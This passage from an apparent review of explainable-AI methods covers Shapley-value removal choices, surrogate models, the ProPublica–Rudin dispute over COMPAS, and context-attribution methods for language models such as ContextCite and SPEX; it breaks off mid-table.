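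A second model, h = 0.2 + 0.6 × P × D, uses postcode where f uses income. The two models give the same score on every record in the data, so the records provide a training algorithm with no basis for choosing between them. Their interventional values are very different, with h giving postcode 0.225 and income 0. These values correctly describe how each model responds to its inputs, but the models differ only on off-data inputs. The conditional values are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10 for both models, because they depend only on scores that real applicants could receive.

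Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied how trained models behave in such regions. They tested partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which shuffles one column across the records and measures how much the model's error increases. Both combine one record's value with the rest of another record, as interventional removal does, though neither is a Shapley method. In the paper's example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy as inputs, so shuffling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

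Hooker and Mentch's main simulation had ten features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of nine of them plus a little noise. Five features had a true weight of 1. When all features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked those five equally. When two of the five were given a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature whose true weight was 1.2. Linear models kept the correct ranking, so the error requires a flexible model as well as correlation. More data reduced the error, but with strong correlation some of it remained even at 5,000 observations.

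A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect on the outcome. Where there were training data, a random forest responded almost entirely to x₁. No training points had one feature high and the other low, so in those regions each tree reused an average from whichever cluster of training points its splits connected to the region. Some trees followed x₁ and others x₂, so the forest responded to both. Neural networks failed differently. A hundred networks trained on similar data made similar predictions where there were data but widely different ones elsewhere.

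The forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a score that gives x₂ some credit is correct about the forest. But it is misleading about how the forest behaves on cases like those in the data, and about the relationship the forest was meant to learn. Hooker and Mentch recommend redrawing a feature conditionally on the others, or retraining the model without it. In their simulations, these alternatives agreed with one another and lowered the scores of correlated features, since correlated features can stand in for each other. On bike-rental data, temperature looked important when they shuffled it but quite unimportant when they also retrained the model. However, retraining produces a different model from the f being explained.

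Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also argue that extrapolation errors appear in all non-trivial measures of variable importance that shuffle values without restriction. They propose three replacements. The first redraws a feature's values conditional on the other features. The second uses knockoffs, which are synthetic columns that imitate the correlations among the real ones. The third restricts the design of accumulated local effects plots, which add up the model's responses to small changes in a feature.

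### The dispute over removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the main case for interventional removal. A model's inputs cause its output, because the program computes the output from them. To measure the effect of one input, they argue, we should set it and leave the others distributed as they were, which is what an intervention means in causal inference. For example, observing that an applicant has a high income tells us something about their postcode, but typing a high income into the program doesn't change the postcode field. The argument concerns only the program, so it needs no assumptions about what causes what in the world outside it.

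Their simplest example is a model that returns x₁ regardless of x₂, on data where the two features are always equal. For an input of (1, 1), conditional removal gives each feature 0.25. Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and under conditional removal v depends on whether x₂ is known, even though f does not depend on x₂.

They also ran experiments on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean. Values from interventional removal came closer to this standard than values from conditional removal, both on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human activity. This result gives little independent support for interventional removal, because Lundberg and Lee had already shown that for a linear model the standard is itself the interventional Shapley value. The experiments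 measure how much the two versions can differ on correlated data, but they can't show which one a user should want.

Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar conclusion about conditional removal by checking the axioms against f. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, yet the conditional values for the other seven were not zero. They warn that an analyst auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a feature it never uses.

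Estimating conditional averages directly from the records causes a second problem. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, then knowing blood pressure identifies the patient and therefore determines the prediction. When every value is unique, whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, so all ten features get equal Shapley values, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting similar patients as matches avoids the problem, but the Shapley values then depend on how similar patients must be to count as a match.

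Sundararajan and Najmi disagree with Janzing and colleagues about whether to average at all. They take the model x₁ + x₂ with two independent features, each of which can be 1 or 2. With averaging, the two features get different Shapley values at the input (2, 2) if one of them is 2 more often than the other, although the model treats them alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. They prefer a single explicit baseline, for which they prove their own uniqueness theorem. Janzing and colleagues reply that the difference makes sense, because a feature value further from its average does more to explain why the prediction is unusual. The two approaches answer different questions, namely why the prediction is 4 rather than the average and why it is 4 rather than the baseline's 2.

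Conditional removal has defenders. Some researchers have argued that interventional values can be wrong when features are highly correlated, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) recounts, and the evidence on extrapolation gives this argument some support. Conditional values also show how much learning a feature's value should change our expectation of the score. Someone who knows only that an applicant lives in the district should expect 0.5 rather than 0.35. But the 0.10 for postcode is false as a statement about which inputs the lender's program responds to, so it is not behaviourally faithful.

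*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third version, which intervenes on features in the real world and includes the resulting changes in other features. In the toy example, if living in the district leads to a well-paid job, moving someone there raises their income and then their score, and postcode gets 0.10. If instead high earners choose to live in the district, moving someone there doesn't change their income, and postcode gets 0. The model and the records are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs another source of information to determine the direction of causation.

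In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues argue that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve does not match their proposed uses. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. An applicant with a high income and high debt, who scores 0.2, illustrates the mismatch. The interventional values are +0.075 for income and −0.225 for debt, but neither shows that paying off the debt would raise the score by 0.6.

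### When irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have claimed to have found a different fault in Shapley values, one that does not depend on correlation between features. In their examples, the features are independent and every combination is equally common, so interventional and conditional removal give the same values.

The standard of comparison is a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

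One of the smallest counterexamples has two yes/no features, and the prediction to explain is the output 1 at the input (1, 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is sufficient on its own and x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 0, and x₂ receives the entire 0.25 difference between the output and the average.

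*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values, relevant features can have values of zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs Boolean functions (those with only yes/no inputs and outputs) that show these failures for any number of variables. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show that the problem is not limited to Boolean functions, which critics could call artificial. They describe a model with two real-valued inputs and a continuous output in which the only relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in the many publications that build on SHAP.

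The arithmetic is correct, but its significance depends on what "irrelevant" means. In the table, x₂ changes the output by 2 points when x₁ is 0, so it is irrelevant only to this one prediction, where x₁ is 1. Similarly, for the toy lender's applicant with a high income and high debt, the debt alone guarantees a score of 0.2, so income is irrelevant, yet its interventional value is +0.075. That value is correct as an average, because a high income raises the expected score when debt is unknown.

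*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already described Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid standards. Shapley values give average weights over a neighbourhood of the input, while minimal sufficient sets contain the features the model uses on that input alone. On this view, the counterexamples prove that the two standards can conflict completely, not that Shapley values are miscalculated. They are still a serious warning for users, because someone who reads a score of 0 as "this feature did not matter here" will be wrong about x₁. The scores don't show that two opposite effects have cancelled.

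### Corrected scores

Huang and Marques-Silva at first concluded that Shapley values should be abandoned. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that the problem was that the formula counts sets of features it should disallow. In their later work, they blame only the choice of v. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets credit only in orders where adding it makes the set sufficient. Shapley and Martin Shubik used a similar rule in 1954 to measure the power of voters, giving a voter credit when their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

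In the counterexample, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the toy lender's approved applicant, income and debt each get 1/2 and postcode gets 0. For the applicant with a high income and high debt, debt gets 1 and income gets 0. A feature's exact score is 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) adds that two trees that always give the same predictions get the same corrected scores, which was not true of the original TreeSHAP.

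The correction has two drawbacks. The scores add up to 1 instead of to the difference between the prediction and the average, so they no longer show how many points a feature added to or subtracted from the prediction. They are also hard to compute. Even for very simple classes of classifier, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that no score that respects relevance can therefore be computed efficiently, unless NP-hard problems are easier than almost everyone believes.

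Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates the scores from random orders and checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every input in the sample that matches the applicant on those features gets the same prediction as the applicant. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven data sets and five types of model, using the same sample for both tools. They measured agreement between the two rankings' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on iris flowers, which has four features, about 0.2 for nearest-neighbour classifiers on two of the larger data sets, and zero for a neural network on images of handwritten digits. They summarize this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the small data sets. Low agreement doesn't show which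 ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things.

When sufficiency is checked against a sample, the scores also depend on whether the sample includes off-data inputs, the same choice that divided the interventional and conditional approaches. Suppose the sample is the toy lender's own records, in which postcode always equals income. Every applicant in the records with low debt and a postcode in the district scores 0.8, so postcode and debt count as a sufficient set, and so do income and debt. The corrected scores become 2/3 for debt, 1/6 for income and 1/6 for postcode. If the sample also includes high earners from outside the district and low earners from inside it, postcode's score returns to 0, but those applicants are off-data inputs.

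## Can a simpler copy of a whole model show what the model relies on?

LIME and Shapley values explain one prediction at a time, whereas a global surrogate is a readable copy of the whole model. To build one, an analyst labels many inputs with the model's output instead of the true answer, then trains a small decision tree, a rule list (a chain of if-then rules) or a linear model on them. The analyst then reports the copy's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the model's, on inputs held back from training.

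### Growing and grading a copy

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, shows why it helps to be able to query the model. Algorithms that grow decision trees run short of examples because every split divides the data. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to a branch and runs the network on them. It draws each feature separately from the values in that branch's training examples, so it only partly preserves correlations between features. For each leaf, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree, then splits the leaf with the largest product. The analyst stops the process while the tree is still small enough to read.

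*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) grades such a copy by adding up its disagreement with the model over a set of inputs. The usual measures are the agreement rate for decisions and R² for numerical outputs. Four copies of the toy lender show that these two measures can give different impressions. The lender's score is 0.2 + 0.6 × I × D, and it approves applicants who score above 0.5. All eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

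| Copy of the toy lender | R² | Same decision as the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.35 | 0% | 75% |
| Tree with one split, on income | 33% | 75% |
| Weighted sum, 0.05 + 0.3 × I + 0.3 × D | 67% | 100% |
| Tree with two splits, on income and then debt | 100% | 100% |

The copy that always outputs 0.35 rejects everybody and still agrees with the lender three times out of four, because the lender rejects most applicants. An agreement rate therefore means little until we compare it with the rate for a copy that always gives the same answer.

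A small model can rarely copy a real model exactly. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted surrogates to DeBERTa, a language model trained to grade essays, using observable characteristics of the essays. Random forests did well, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.95, but left 5% to 19% of the variance in DeBERTa's grades unexplained. A random forest is too complicated to read, so the study used SHAP to explain the forest. It cautions that the SHAP values describe only the part of the grading that the forest captured.

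Even an R² of 100% doesn't show which features the model uses, because a copy can use postcode instead of income and still match every score if the two always coincide in the records. Anyone who can run the lender's program can find out which one it uses by entering a high earner from outside the district, but someone with only the records can't, because they include no such applicant.

The copy is also likely to mislead if the analyst lacks a feature that the model uses. Suppose that postcode matches income in 90% of the records, debt is unrelated to both, and the analyst has no income column. Among applicants with low debt, the average score is 0.74 inside the district and 0.26 outside it. The best copy therefore adds 0.48 points for living in the district and explains 76% of the variance, even though moving house would not change anyone's score.

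### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Some methods summarize a model's response to a single feature as a curve, without copying the whole model. A partial dependence plot takes every record, sets the feature to a chosen value v, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of record i)

The analyst repeats this for a range of values to draw the curve.

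An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot avoids most of the off-data inputs that this procedure creates. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each interval, the analyst takes only the records inside it, sets the feature to the interval's upper end and then its lower end, and averages the difference between the two outputs. Adding up these average differences from left to right gives the curve, which analysts usually shift so its average is zero.

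The two plots can disagree when features are correlated. Suppose a score is income × savings, both scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, and each applicant's savings equal their income. At an income of v, partial dependence averages v × savings over all applicants and gives v/2, a straight line with a slope of 0.5. ALE uses only applicants whose income is near v. Their savings are also near v, so the slope there is v, and the accumulated curve is v²/2 before shifting. For applicants near the top of the range, a little extra income raises the score at a rate close to 1, as ALE indicates. Partial dependence gives about half that rate because it also averages over combinations that no applicant has, such as a high income with no savings.

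However, the ALE curve adds up small changes for different people. It rises by 0.5 from one end to the other, but an applicant with savings of 1 whose income went from 0 to 1 would gain a full point. Neither plot shows that income matters only in combination with savings. Both plots also require access to the model, because the analyst has to run it on altered records.

### A close copy that misses the model's advantage

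People often choose a neural network over a simpler model because it predicts better, so they may expect an explanation to show where the advantage comes from. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025; in the ICLR 2026 programme) tested whether a close copy of the network shows this. Eshbaugh trained a linear model and a neural network on the same data, then trained a second linear model, the surrogate, on the network's outputs. The fidelity column gives the surrogate's R² against the network, and the other columns give each model's R² against the true answers.

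| Data | Fidelity of surrogate | Linear model | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve, x × sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The low fidelity on the synthetic curve clearly shows that the surrogate is useless. On the insurance data, the surrogate predicts costs worse than both the network and a linear model trained directly on the data, even though its fidelity of 0.92 looks reassuring.

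Part of this result follows from the design. If the best linear model of the costs reaches 0.78, no linear copy of the network can do better on the same data. The network's gain from 0.78 to 0.87 must then come from the part of its output that the copy leaves out, which is only 8% of the variance in the network's outputs.

The surrogate's drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same people's data, the 0.11 gap between them would mean that the network's errors were mostly linear in the features, and that a linear correction would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98. That seems implausible, so some of the gap may come from how the surrogate was fitted or tested.

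Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of areas by income, then tested it on the richest and poorest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the richest tenth. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group, but 0.086 lower in the richest tenth. So a reader could not tell from fidelity that the network had lost its advantage. The surrogate may still describe the network well, but a close copy of a model is poor evidence about the world the model predicts.

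### What ProPublica fitted to COMPAS

The most disputed copy of a model is a copy of COMPAS, a set of scores that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe (now called equivant), which sells COMPAS, keeps the exact formula secret. Outside researchers can't run it on inputs of their choice, so they can only fit models to scores it has already produced, usually without some of the information used to calculate them.

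In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and matched those assessed before trial with their criminal records. COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who received a medium or high score. A logistic regression is a weighted sum that predicts the logarithm of the odds. The features were:

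- race and sex
- age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45)
- the number of prior offences
- whether the current charge was a misdemeanour
- whether the person went on to reoffend within two years

The weight for black defendants, compared with white ones, was 0.477. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, after controlling for the other features. A similar regression for COMPAS's separate violent crime score gave 77%. ProPublica's original article went further, claiming that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

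The 45% figure applies to one kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same details it gives 25.9%, which is 45% more. If both men have ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, so the black man is only 10% more likely to get a medium or high score. The weight on race is the same in both cases, but the percentage increase depends on the white man's chance.

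According to ProPublica, race is not among the 137 questions on the COMPAS questionnaire, so changing a defendant's recorded race would not change the score. The regression's weight of 0.477 on race must therefore come from something correlated with race in the records. COMPAS might use answers about jobs or education that differ between black and white defendants and that ProPublica didn't have, which would make race a proxy feature for those answers. Or the regression might describe the effect of age or criminal history badly, and the weight on race might compensate for that error.

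### A reconstruction from the lowest scores

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued that the regression modeled age incorrectly. Northpointe's practitioner guide gives the violent score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and employment, and history of noncompliance. Both age terms have negative weights, so older people get lower scores. If this formula is exact, each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount.

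The team tested this without knowing most of the inputs. They looked for the people with the lowest possible score at each age, who should be those arrested for the first time at their current age and with nothing else against them. Such people differ only in age, so under the published formula their scores should fall along a straight line at the bottom of a plot of score against age. Instead the bottom edge was curved. Rudin and colleagues fitted it with connected straight segments, using about 100 people for each score:

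| Score | Age range | Fall per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33 | 0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | 0.033 |
| General | over 50 | 0.021 |
| Violent | up to 22 | 0.205 |
| Violent | 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Violent | over 48 | 0.026 |

These are raw scores, which COMPAS later converts to the scale of 1 to 10.

The method assumes that, at most ages, the records include someone with the lowest possible value on every input except age. The team could check this only in part, because they had none of the twelve items on education and employment. If hardly any 19-year-olds have the best possible job and education record, the edge would be too high at that age, and it could curve even if the formula were linear. The team acknowledged that a formula linear in age could still produce scores that depend non-linearly on age.

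If the curve is right, ProPublica's age bands are too coarse. The reconstructed age term for the general score falls by almost 0.9 points between the ages of 25 and 45, yet the regression puts everyone in that range in a single category. In the Broward County data, black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. If they were five years younger on average within that band, age alone would raise their average score by about 0.2 points, and a regression that includes only the band would attribute most of this to race. The problem is worse for the violent score, where the age term falls by about a point between 18 and 25.

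An early version of the study, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), wrongly stated that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica used age bands, and the published version corrects the mistake. The objection in both versions is that when a surrogate gives one feature's effect the wrong shape, the error can end up in the weights of correlated features.

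Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. Adding race made little difference, and they concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

| Predicting the score minus the age curve | Typical error without race | Typical error with race |
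|---|---|---|
| General, linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| General, boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Violent, linear model | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Violent, boosted trees | 0.452 | 0.443 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The errors fell by 2% to 3% in every comparison, including those with two other types of model. Accuracy can also improve only slightly when there is a noticeable gap between groups, because individual scores vary much more than group averages. If the data consisted of two racial groups of equal size, the linear model's improvement on the general score would correspond to an average gap of about 0.2 points, as much as four years of age changes a young defendant's score. And the team wrote only that a correct age term "could mitigate" the problem in ProPublica's regression, not that the weight on race would disappear.

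Rudin and colleagues could explain surprisingly little of the COMPAS scores. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history predicted what remained of the general score poorly. Some people with long records had the lowest possible violent score, including a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges. The researchers suspect errors in the data that went into COMPAS, but they can't rule out errors in their own data.

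### The replies

ProPublica had defended the regression in 2016, before anyone raised the shape of the age curve. Northpointe had argued that it was misspecified and the percentages miscalculated. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that they wanted to know whether race was related to the score after controlling for other factors, not to predict who would reoffend. They found that race was related to the score. This is a fair defence of the regression as a summary of the records, but it doesn't justify the claim to have isolated the effect of race, because the regression lacked inputs that COMPAS uses.

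Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied to the reconstruction in a commentary, *Setting the Record Straight*. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer its main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide "a clearly informal description" and wrote that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that COMPAS may transform age in a non-linear way, and objected that practitioners would naturally take the equation literally. The reply supports their conclusion about the guide, but it doesn't confirm the curve they reconstructed, because the company did not publish the transformation.

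Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges. When the team repeated the analysis with arrests, the lower edge of the plot against criminal history became somewhat clearer, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Their earlier finding that criminal history hardly matters may therefore be partly a result of counting charges.

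Another correction is that most of the questionnaire's 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used to predict risk, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018). Rudin and colleagues agree that the violent score depends on at most 26 of them. They also report that Northpointe described the model as a logistic regression on a small number of transformed features, and that the company was trying to make it public under a patent. They see the formula's simplicity as a reason to publish it, and they use the case to argue for readable models instead of black boxes with added explanations.

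### What the records can settle

Together, the records and the company's statements show that the formula in the guide does not fully describe COMPAS. They also show that race is not an input, and that black defendants in Broward County were more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same values for ProPublica's other features.

They don't establish why. Neither team had defendants' answers about education and employment, which both scores use, or about substance abuse, which the general score uses. If those answers raise black defendants' scores, then COMPAS gives different scores to black and white defendants of the same age and criminal history, even though it never uses race directly. If the answers don't raise those scores, the gap may come from the coarse age bands or from errors in the records. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS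 have the ground truth, so outsiders can't verify the team's hypotheses either.

Someone with the formula and the questionnaires could answer much of this in an afternoon. They could replace each defendant's answers about work and education with an average answer, recompute the scores, and see how much of the gap between black and white defendants remains. Defendants don't have full access to the scoring process, but according to Jackson and Mendoza, the agencies that use COMPAS already do.

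### Unequal errors are a different question

ProPublica's best-known finding doesn't depend on the regression. The reporters compared the scores of 7,214 people with whether they reoffended over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending. Medium and high scores count here as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
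| Reoffended, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk, and reoffended | 63% | 59% |

These figures are calculated only from scores and outcomes, so they don't depend on the formula that produced the scores, and a mistake about age can't affect them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year files, which kept too many people who had reoffended. This inflates the overall rate of reoffending but has little effect on the first two rows, because each includes only people with the same outcome.

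Northpointe objected that ProPublica had neglected the difference in how often the two groups reoffend. Arithmetic explains why this matters. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, V the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and M the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as low risk. The share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

In ProPublica's data, p is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If a higher-risk rating were as reliable for black defendants as for white ones (the same V) and missed the same share of reoffenders (the same M), 38% of black non-reoffenders would be rated higher risk, against 23% of white non-reoffenders. Most of the gap would therefore remain. The calculation explains the gap but doesn't make it harmless to people the score wrongly rates as higher risk.

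Critics and defenders of COMPAS have often treated these two questions as one. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. Whether they are right depends on whether "biased" means that the score relies on race or that its errors fall more heavily on one group. Rudin and colleagues showed the difference with a model that uses only a defendant's age and was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure of errors.

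## How are language models explained from their inputs and outputs?

Altering inputs and recording outputs also works on a language model, once the analyst has chosen the features and the output. A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by choosing one token after another. The features are pieces of the prompt, such as words, sentences or documents retrieved by a search tool. The output is usually the probability that the model would write its original response, which is the product of the probabilities of that response's tokens. One run is enough to compute this probability, because the analyst supplies the original response with the altered prompt and the model doesn't have to write anything new.

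Removing a feature is simpler for a language model than for a credit model, because a language model accepts texts of varying length and the analyst can delete a sentence. But deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite*. If a text states where John lives, then where Charlie lives, and then that "he" sometimes travels, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

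The main new difficulty with language models is the amount of computation required. By default, LIME runs the model on 5,000 altered copies of the input. This takes little computation for a credit model, but far more for a language model with billions of parameters, especially when the prompt is long.

### ContextCite

ContextCite adapts LIME to find which parts of a context led a model to write a particular statement. It has five steps:

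1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of them, keeping each source with probability 1/2.
3. Run the model to get p, the probability of the original statement, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). For a long statement p is tiny, so this is almost the same as log p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 32 and 256 times, then use the lasso to fit a weighted sum of on/off indicators, one for each source.
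5. Report the weights as the sources' scores.

The method doesn't use a kernel to weight the copies, so one that has lost half its sentences counts as much as one that has lost a single sentence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used KernelSHAP's weighting instead, the top-ranked sources had less effect on the response, especially with few runs.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. If k of the d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log(d), so going from 100 sources to 200 requires only about 15% more runs. The same runs can be reused for every other statement in the response.

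Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. First, they removed the k highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. A fall of 4.6 means the statement became 100 times less likely. Second, they removed new random sets of sources, predicted the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and compared the predicted ranking with the actual one. The result is a rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

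They ran both tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering data sets and one of news summaries. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one source at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later reported rank correlations for ContextCite of 0.87 to 0.97 on Llama 3 8B and 0.77 to 0.90 on Qwen3 32B. The lowest figure for each model came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Another method, AttriBoT, approximates the effect of removing each source alone. On Qwen3 8B, removing AttriBoT's top sources lowered the log-probability much more than removing ContextCite's. Trinh and colleagues note that each test favours methods that use the same kind of removal as the test.

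### When sources repeat or complete each other

A weighted sum assumes that each source has the same effect whichever other sources are present. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and documents A and B both give the year. Either document alone raises the correct answer's score by 4 points, and adding the other doesn't raise it further. If the user instead asks where the bridge's architect was born, and A names the architect while B gives the architect's birthplace, the score rises only if both are present.

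| Documents in the prompt | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| **Weight of each document in the linear fit** | **2** | **2** |
| **Fall when one document is removed from the full prompt** | **0** | **4** |

Ignoring the lasso's slight shrinkage, the best linear fit is 1 + 2A + 2B in the first case and −1 + 2A + 2B in the second. Both fits are off by 1 on every row, explain 67% of the variance, and have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true scores. The documents' weights are the same in both cases, and so are their Shapley values, which are also 2 and 2. Yet removing one document leaves the score unchanged in the first case and reduces it to 0 in the second. Scoring each document by the effect of removing it distinguishes the cases, but in the first it gives both documents a score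 of 0, as if the answer depended on neither.

More copies make the problem worse. If five documents each contain the answer, the linear weight of each is only 0.25. A random removal deletes all five once in 32 times, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs will do so. If none does, every run gives the same score and ContextCite assigns all five documents a weight of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they advise users to check the fit on a few held-out removals. In this example, those extra removals would probably also miss the case where all five documents are deleted.

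Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap is common when several passages are relevant to the same question. They gave models cybersecurity questions with six passages each and measured how much the passages improved the accuracy of the answers. On Qwen3 32B, the three passages that ContextCite ranked highest alone gave 78% of the improvement, but removing them lost only 19% of it. For TracLLM, a method designed for long contexts, the figures were 100% and 44%. The other three passages must have supplied much of the same information.

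### SPEX and ProxySPEX

An explanation can distinguish the two cases in the table if it includes a term for the pair of documents. Let a be −1 if document A is present and +1 if it is absent, and define b in the same way for document B. The scores are then exactly:

- Either is enough: 3 − a − b − a × b
- Both are needed: 1 − a − b + a × b

The terms for the single documents are the same whether the documents repeat or complete each other, but the sign of the product shows which they do. Any function of which sources are present can be written as a sum of such products, called its Fourier transform. The number of products makes this difficult, since a context of 128 sentences has 341,376 possible groups of three, and older methods that check every group can handle only about 20 features.

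*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by assuming that only a few products have large coefficients. It chooses its removals so that it can use the outputs to calculate the sum of the coefficients in each of 256 groups. Many of these groups should contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the removals with certain sources switched from present to absent or the reverse. Each switch flips the sign of a coefficient if its product includes an odd number of the switched sources, so the pattern of signs identifies the product. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code, so it can recover the pattern even when noise has corrupted some signs. Identifying each product makes the remaining sums easier to separate, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more products.

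Kang and colleagues measured fidelity as R² on 10,000 new random removals. On inputs of up to about 1,000 features, SPEX improved fidelity by up to 20% over methods that don't model interactions. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important group of three sentences was exactly the set that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a pattern in how sources interact. If a group of three sources has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. In tests on reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one source from an important group were themselves important. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the outputs from random removals and calculates the Fourier coefficients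 from the trees. About 200 coefficients retain nearly all of the fidelity.

| Method | Runs for 100 sources | Includes interactions |
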